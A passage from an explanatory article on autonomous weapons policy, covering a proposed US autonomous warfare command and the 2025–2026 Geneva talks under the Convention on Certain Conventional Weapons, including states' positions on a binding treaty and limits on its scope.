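The president can create the command under existing law but must notify Congress within 60 days, and the commander would need Senate confirmation, as Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) explains. Congressional support looked doubtful in December, judging by Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. According to the Pentagon's memo, Hegseth can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress passes no legislation.

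### What governments agreed in Geneva

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. An expert group worked on a text about autonomous weapons until September 2026. Drafts its chair circulated in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and proposed limits on targets, area and duration. The term "context-appropriate" gives governments as much discretion as "appropriate levels" does in the American policy.

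In November, a conference of the convention's members gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible, Anews reports. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a treaty immediately, as 163 states had urged at the General Assembly a month earlier. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block what most states want.

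Governments that favour a treaty have given several reasons. Austria, which has led the effort at the General Assembly, argues that decisions about who lives and dies must stay with people. Pakistan has warned that autonomous weapons would make it easier to start a war and give technologically advanced states an advantage. Latin American and Caribbean governments called for urgent negotiations in 2023, partly out of concern that armed groups would acquire the weapons.

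Opponents have also disagreed with one another. Russia has argued that existing law is sufficient. The United States told the talks in 2018 that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties, and it has generally preferred non-binding commitments. India has called a treaty premature. China has supported a ban, but only on weapons that nobody can stop once they are launched, a definition that would cover few real systems. The fear that a rival would cheat underlies all these positions, and it is reasonable because the same drone can be legal or illegal depending on its software.

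A treaty could make some of the measures for operators easier to adopt. ARI acknowledges that a five-second rule would put the United States at a disadvantage against an enemy without one. That objection is weaker if both sides accept the rule and each believes the other is following it.

The treaty would do less about controller intent, because the governments negotiating it are the controllers. The convention also excludes riots and other internal disturbances short of armed conflict. Unless governments agree to give a new protocol a wider scope, it would not apply to a ruler who sent autonomous weapons against protesters.
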